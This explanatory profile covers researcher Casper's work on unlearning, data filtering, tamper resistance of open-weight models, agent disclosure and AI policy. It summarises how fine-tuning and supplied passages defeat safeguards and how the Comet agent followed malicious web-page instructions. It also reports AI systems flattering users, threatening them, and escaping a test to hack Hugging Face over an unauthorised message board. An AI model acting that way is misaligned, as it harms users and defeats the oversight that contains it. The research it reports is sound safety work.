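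The effect was hard to measure because some WMDP-Bio questions gave away their answers. For example, always choosing the longest option scores 46%. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second test in which the model did not see the options side by side. On this test the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology. Representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, did slightly better on the multiple-choice version.

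The main advantage of filtering was resistance to tampering. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which quickly undid circuit breaking, had no effect on them. These results also support the interpretation that unlearned models were recovering knowledge they still had, since models that had never learned the material did not acquire it in a few steps.

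O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very many. Someone equipped to run a hundred can run thousands more at little extra cost. They suggest that good training data would be harder to obtain, noting that WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests. But nobody has established how much this would hinder a determined attacker.

Filtering also fails if someone gives the model the missing information. The filtered models answered questions well when the team supplied a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but combining fine-tuning with the supplied passage defeated every defence the researchers tried. A person who can find the right passage can also read it without a model, so the model may add little. It may help more with long tasks, where the hard part is putting many passages together.

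Filtering also does not work for every kind of harm. Other researchers have found that removing toxic text from training data does not reliably make models safer. The team suspects that filtering is better at keeping out precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, than at preventing general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime.

### Open-weight models in 2026

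These results matter most for open-weight models, which became Casper's main concern. In a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) reported finding about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that people had modified to remove safeguards. He called making open-weight models safer "the most important and probably the most interesting" use of research on safeguards. That year, he and the Oxford computer scientist Yarin Gal also wrote a comment for *Nature* on managing the risks of open-weight models.

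By then, researchers had proposed dozens of defences against tampering but had tested them in different ways. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a project Casper contributed to, put 21 open-weight models through the same nine kinds of attack. It scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly the model complied, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test. Every model reached at least 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it.

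Five of the 21 had extra defences, including latent adversarial training, which mostly made no difference. One defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model had lost more than half of its general ability before any attack. Casper had not designed latent adversarial training to resist people with access to the weights, so its failure here is not very surprising. Early tests on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, gave similar results. Hossain and colleagues' benchmark covers models trained to refuse harmful requests but not models trained on filtered data, so *Deep Ignorance* remains the more promising result.

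In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) set out 16 unsolved problems in filtering data, resisting tampering, testing for it, releasing models in stages and tracking copies. They also read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. The documentation for six mentioned choosing training data for safety, if only in a sentence. None mentioned training to resist tampering, and only the documentation for OpenAI's gpt-oss included tampering tests. Developers may do more than they document, but outsiders can't tell whether they do.

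A larger review, which Casper co-wrote for the research organisation RAND, had a similar result. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four criteria for evaluations that account for the particular risks of open weights. Of 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, one met all four criteria and most met none.

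### Would keeping weights closed be safer?

The main argument for restricting open weights is that nobody can recall them after release. In April 2025 outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over 3 million times a month. Modified open-weight image generators have also become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to studies that Casper and colleagues cite.

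Others think restrictions could make AI less safe. In *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter that Microsoft (2026) and NVIDIA both published, the signatories argue that closed models can be stolen, misused or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and concentrates power, while open weights let many people find faults and build protections. The R Street Institute, a think tank, asks in *Model Panic* whether restricting one provider controls a dangerous ability or just sends people elsewhere for it.

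Both companies have a commercial stake in the outcome, and Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow. The argument about research is still good, and Casper's own career supports it. All the models in the unlearning study came from Llama 3, whose weights Meta had released. Open weights also give every researcher much of the access that the audit paper urged companies to grant to a few.

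The letter's comparison with open-source software is weaker. When volunteers fix a flaw in a program, most users want the repair, but someone who wants a model for its dangerous abilities will keep the old copy or remove the new safeguard. Having more people look for faults doesn't prevent this unless the safeguards can withstand tampering, and so far most can't.

Casper and colleagues expect a good outcome to involve both open and closed models. They accept that keeping some models closed might seriously hinder science or concentrate power, and that others might be too dangerous to release openly even with safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system that allows more openness for models that developers have shown to be safe. Such a system would need tampering tests that people trust, and would have to cover open models. According to MacCarthy's *US Government's AI Risk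 Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), the government's voluntary safety reviews apparently leave them out.

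## What has Casper done in AI policy, and what does Casper now argue?

In 2022 and 2023, Casper began to think that governing AI well was a bigger obstacle than inventing better safeguards. By June 2026, he told Shapira, governance made up about half of his work. He is a writer for the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He is also a lead writer for the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of priorities for safety research, including its 2026 edition. According to his Harvard Kennedy School profile, he "never has and never will work for big tech" and has never signed an agreement not to criticise a company.

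Casper and Anka Reuel run a lab at the Kennedy School for technical AI governance, meaning technical research that supports rules and oversight. The Belfer Center's *Technical AI Governance Research* describes the lab's first projects. One report makes nine predictions about how a major terrorist attack using AI could happen. Another project, the AI Observatory, studies how people use chatbots, using 85,633 conversational turns that people agreed to share. AI companies also publish usage reports, but these focus more on work-related use. Anthropic's method would have filtered out 48% of the Observatory's conversations.

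### What companies disclose about AI agents

Casper has also tried to measure how much companies tell the public. In 2024 he led the first AI Agent Index, a catalogue of systems that carry out tasks such as booking travel or editing files with little supervision. He and the legal scholar Noam Kolt were co-senior authors of the next one, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The team looked up 45 pieces of information on each of 30 prominent agents, in six categories: the product, the company, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with websites and other software, and safety.

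Eight of the 45 items concerned safety, testing and social impact, which makes 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of them, or 56%. They found no results from the company's own safety tests for 25 agents, and nothing about outside testing for 23. Only Anthropic's Claude Code had information on all eight items.

Perplexity's Comet, for example, is an agent that operates a web browser. Users can't easily step in once it has started a task, and security researchers found that it could mistake malicious text on a web page for instructions and carry them out. Yet Staufer and colleagues found no published safety tests of Comet as an agent.

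However, the team read only public documents and did not test any agents, so an empty entry doesn't mean that a company ran no tests. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and four companies sent substantial comments. They also left out safety information about the underlying models. Nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, whose developers publish their own tests. There is a good reason to leave these tests out, since a model with tools and memory can cause harm that it couldn't cause in a chat window. But the omission makes some agents look less thoroughly examined than they are.

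### Should governments wait for more evidence?

If companies don't volunteer this information, governments could require it. Casper had already argued for such rules in response to politicians, investors and researchers who wanted strong evidence of harm before governments regulated AI. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argued that governments that wait for such evidence can make it harder to get.

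Companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons to keep it to themselves. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers advise companies not to write down the dangers they notice, because the documents could help an opponent in court. Some disasters also give little warning. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded.

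The paper also compares calls for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation for years. The comparison shows that such calls can be dishonest, but not that the people now making them about AI are being dishonest. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these people are a varied group who often disagree.

The more useful part of the paper distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. Limited evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is also a reason to adopt process rules that would produce more evidence. The paper lists 15 such measures, including registering advanced models, paying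 for independent risk assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025, by the paper's count, the EU had nine of them fully in place, while the UK and the US each had one, a government AI institute.

The best counter-argument is that many of the people Casper criticises did not oppose rules like these. The paper singles out an article by seventeen researchers, but that article asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies. It also called for a registry, evaluations and incident reporting, though it didn't explain what regulators should do about them. Much of the disagreement disappears once both sides distinguish disclosure rules from restrictions.

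The remaining issue is cost. Casper and colleagues call the harm from requiring too many companies to register "practically negligible", and note that the largest developers have already promised to do much of the rest of the list. But the list also includes requiring independent assessments and letting courts compare one company's safety documents with its competitors'. These measures could be expensive even if the rules forbade nothing, and would achieve little without regulators able to judge the results. Still, the Agent Index is good evidence that voluntary disclosure leaves large gaps.

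### A 5 to 10% chance of catastrophe

Casper gave the fullest account of his current views in June 2026 on *Doom Debates*, Shapira's podcast. He put the chance that AI leads to an existential catastrophe at 5 to 10%, compared with Shapira's estimate of about 50%. Casper thinks even his lower figure makes preventing such a catastrophe the top priority.

He supports slowing AI down and would welcome an international treaty to do it. He said he would be happy to make development ten times slower if he could decide for the whole world. In practice, he favours higher taxes on AI companies, more legal liability, more safety requirements and less access to resources. He has some sympathy for the opposing argument that failures should come early, while AI is still fairly weak, just as a climber would rather fall near the ground. But he thinks it is safer not to invite the disruption.

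Casper is more afraid of "the companies and countries that are in charge of very powerful AI systems" than of a superintelligent system that escapes human control, which is Shapira's main worry. He expects people to lose power gradually, as AI takes over more of what they do and a few organisations control it. He compares this with nuclear weapons, which are under their owners' control and are still dangerous because of those owners. The world survived the 1960s, but it still has to manage that risk every year. He likewise calls himself "anti-timelines" because he doesn't expect one decisive moment after which everyone is safe.

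On effective altruism (EA), Casper now calls himself "EA adjacent, adjacent, adjacent", meaning that he still wants his work to do as much good as possible but is less attached to the community.

His evidence comes partly from the failures of 2025. Besides GPT-4o's flattery, he cited two incidents in which Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and let users undress people in photographs. Casper said that by the end of 2023 researchers had understood all these problems well enough to prevent them. None involved the adversarial attacks that he studies. He expects 10 or 100 disasters from carelessness or malice for every one that happens to a responsible developer using the best available methods.

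Shapira replied that people can fix mistakes like these only because they get another try, and that a superintelligent system might not allow one. Casper answered that the world probably leaves more room for error than that, and that even a sudden catastrophe would most likely begin with someone reckless. The incidents of 2025 can't settle the disagreement, because they were all small enough to survive. In his own paper on evidence, Casper had warned against judging a new danger by the record so far, using the Challenger disaster as an example.

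### Why a safe model may not be enough

Casper's main example of the limits of good safeguards comes from image generators. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, a study of sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people made without their consent.

OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 after filtering explicit images out of its training data. The company blocked explicit prompts and the names of celebrities, checked the generated images and suspended suspicious accounts. Users could not remove these protections because the model stayed on OpenAI's servers. Researchers later got it to produce some explicit images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people. Hany Farid, an expert on synthetic media at Berkeley, praised DALL-E's safeguards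 in 404 Media's *Chinese AI Video Generators Unleash a Flood of New Nonconsensual Porn*.

Four months later Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a similar open-weight model. Its training data included pornography and child sexual abuse material, and users could turn off its safety filter by editing the code. In September a tool called DreamBooth let users teach such a model what a particular person looked like from three to five photographs. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 models for making deepfakes, which people had downloaded nearly 15 million times. Of the more than 2,000 it examined in detail, 96% targeted women.

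Casper argues that making individual AI systems safe is not enough to make the AI ecosystem safe. For example, DALL-E 2's safeguards worked, but they couldn't protect anyone from Stable Diffusion. He thinks governments should assume that if an AI system could have a dangerous ability, one eventually will, and should try to make incidents rarer and easier to survive. He compares AI incidents to crime, which governments can reduce but never eliminate.

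The deepfake study gives more reason for optimism about safeguards than Casper did on the podcast. In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2, which it had trained on filtered data. Kamachee and colleagues searched for explicit images on Civitai, the main site for sharing such models. They found 128 results for version 2, compared with more than 179,000 for version 1 and 300,000 for SDXL, a later model that Stability AI appears to have trained on explicit images again. The gap is very large, although other differences between the models may explain part of it.

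This is good evidence that filtering reduces misuse of a particular model, but much weaker evidence that it reduces misuse overall, because people who wanted explicit images could keep using version 1. The same thing seems to be happening with video. Makers of AI pornography began using Alibaba's open model Wan 2.1 within about 24 hours of its release, according to 404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine*.

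Kamachee and colleagues argue that even when one unsafe model is available, everyone else's precautions still matter because each additional obstacle reduces harm. But obstacles don't always last. In May 2025 Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people, and users responded by uploading more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

The example supports Casper's claim about misuse, where an abuser needs only one unsafe tool. It is less relevant to the risk of a rogue system. If the greatest danger came from the world's most powerful model, making that model safe would help a great deal, even if other models remained unsafe.

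### Should researchers stop working on alignment?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their creators want. Casper told Shapira that he would like to halt this research for systems smarter than people. He would probably press a button to stop work on automating alignment research and on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily check.

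He had been more moderate a year earlier. *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (Casper, 2025) argued that AI companies and their allies gave alignment too much attention. When readers objected, he replied that he was not saying alignment solutions shouldn't exist.

One of his reasons is that alignment mostly prevents accidents by well-meaning developers, and an obedient system can be even more useful to someone with bad intentions. He also thinks alignment lets companies present themselves as responsible while avoiding questions about their own power. A commenter on the essay replied that some laboratories study dangerous viruses without adequate precautions, but that didn't make inventing better containment a waste of time. In the commenter's view, some people can develop the precautions while others make sure that laboratories use them.

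That is a good answer unless the precautions themselves increase the danger, which is Casper's third argument. He bases it on the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who studied coal. A more efficient steam engine burns less coal for the same work, but it is also cheaper to run, so people may use engines so much more that they burn more coal in total. Similarly, if alignment research makes each AI system less risky, companies may deploy so many more of them that the total risk goes up:

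total risk = risk per deployment × number of deployments

In an invented example, 100 deployments with a risk of 4 each have a total risk of 400. If alignment research cuts the risk of each deployment to 1, the total falls to 100. It then exceeds the original 400 only if the number of deployments more than quadruples.

The research must also cause the growth. If deployments would have increased fivefold anyway, because AI was becoming cheaper and more capable, the total would be 2,000 without the research and 500 with it. So the rapid spread of AI is not enough to show that the paradox applies.

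Casper did not estimate the effect and said only that he struggles to see how it could be absent. His best historical evidence is probably RLHF, which safety researchers helped develop. RLHF made language models much easier to turn into products and very likely increased their use. But it made models more helpful as well as safer, so it is hard to say how much of the growth came from lower risk, or whether total risk is higher than it would have been without RLHF.

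The calculation also treats all deployments as equally dangerous. If Shapira is right that there may be no second chance, the first superintelligent system could matter more than all the others together, and reducing its risk from 4 to 1 would be a clear improvement. Casper would then have to argue that alignment research makes companies willing to build a system they would otherwise have delayed or never built. That is possible, but it depends on whether companies would hold back without that research, and he himself doubts their restraint.

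Shapira expects most current alignment research to be irrelevant to much more powerful systems, and he doesn't defend it. But he wants a pause, and he worries that attacking alignment researchers would make the case for it harder to explain.

Casper makes an exception for research that removes abilities from a model, including much of his own. He says the resulting models are safer "because they're dumb in certain domains". A model that knows nothing about biological weapons is less useful to a terrorist, whereas better instruction-following may make a model more useful to one.

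But this doesn't avoid the Jevons paradox. A company that has removed dangerous biology knowledge from a model may release weights it would otherwise have kept private, and the model would still have its other abilities. If the removal were complete and permanent, extra copies would add no biological risk. In Casper's own experiments, though, a little retraining brought back most of the supposedly removed knowledge, so his exception is only as strong as the safeguards. He hopes researchers can make open models about ten times more resistant to tampering in the next few years, and says he might then move entirely from technical work to governance.

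### After the Hugging Face hack

In the June interview, Casper partly agreed with people who describe AI as a "normal technology". They expect it to spread slowly, as earlier inventions did, and he thought years would pass between AI becoming able to do many jobs and actually doing them. He also said that none of the 2025 failures he had discussed involved even "an agent accomplishing a complex task".

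A month later, one did. On July 16 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its infrastructure. *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that OpenAI then said the agents were running on its own models, which had been made less likely to refuse hacking requests. The models had escaped from an internal test. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, called the attack a turning point. According to Ingram, a later investigation by the evaluation organisation METR found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

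After the hack, Casper rejected the "normal technology" view. He had agreed with its prediction about how fast businesses will adopt AI, and the incident doesn't show that they will adopt it any faster. It is stronger evidence against his expectation that serious trouble will rarely start with a leading developer's honest mistake. He could reply that this was another preventable failure because OpenAI should have contained the test better. Hugging Face also survived, so people got the second chance that Shapira doubts they would get with a superintelligent system.
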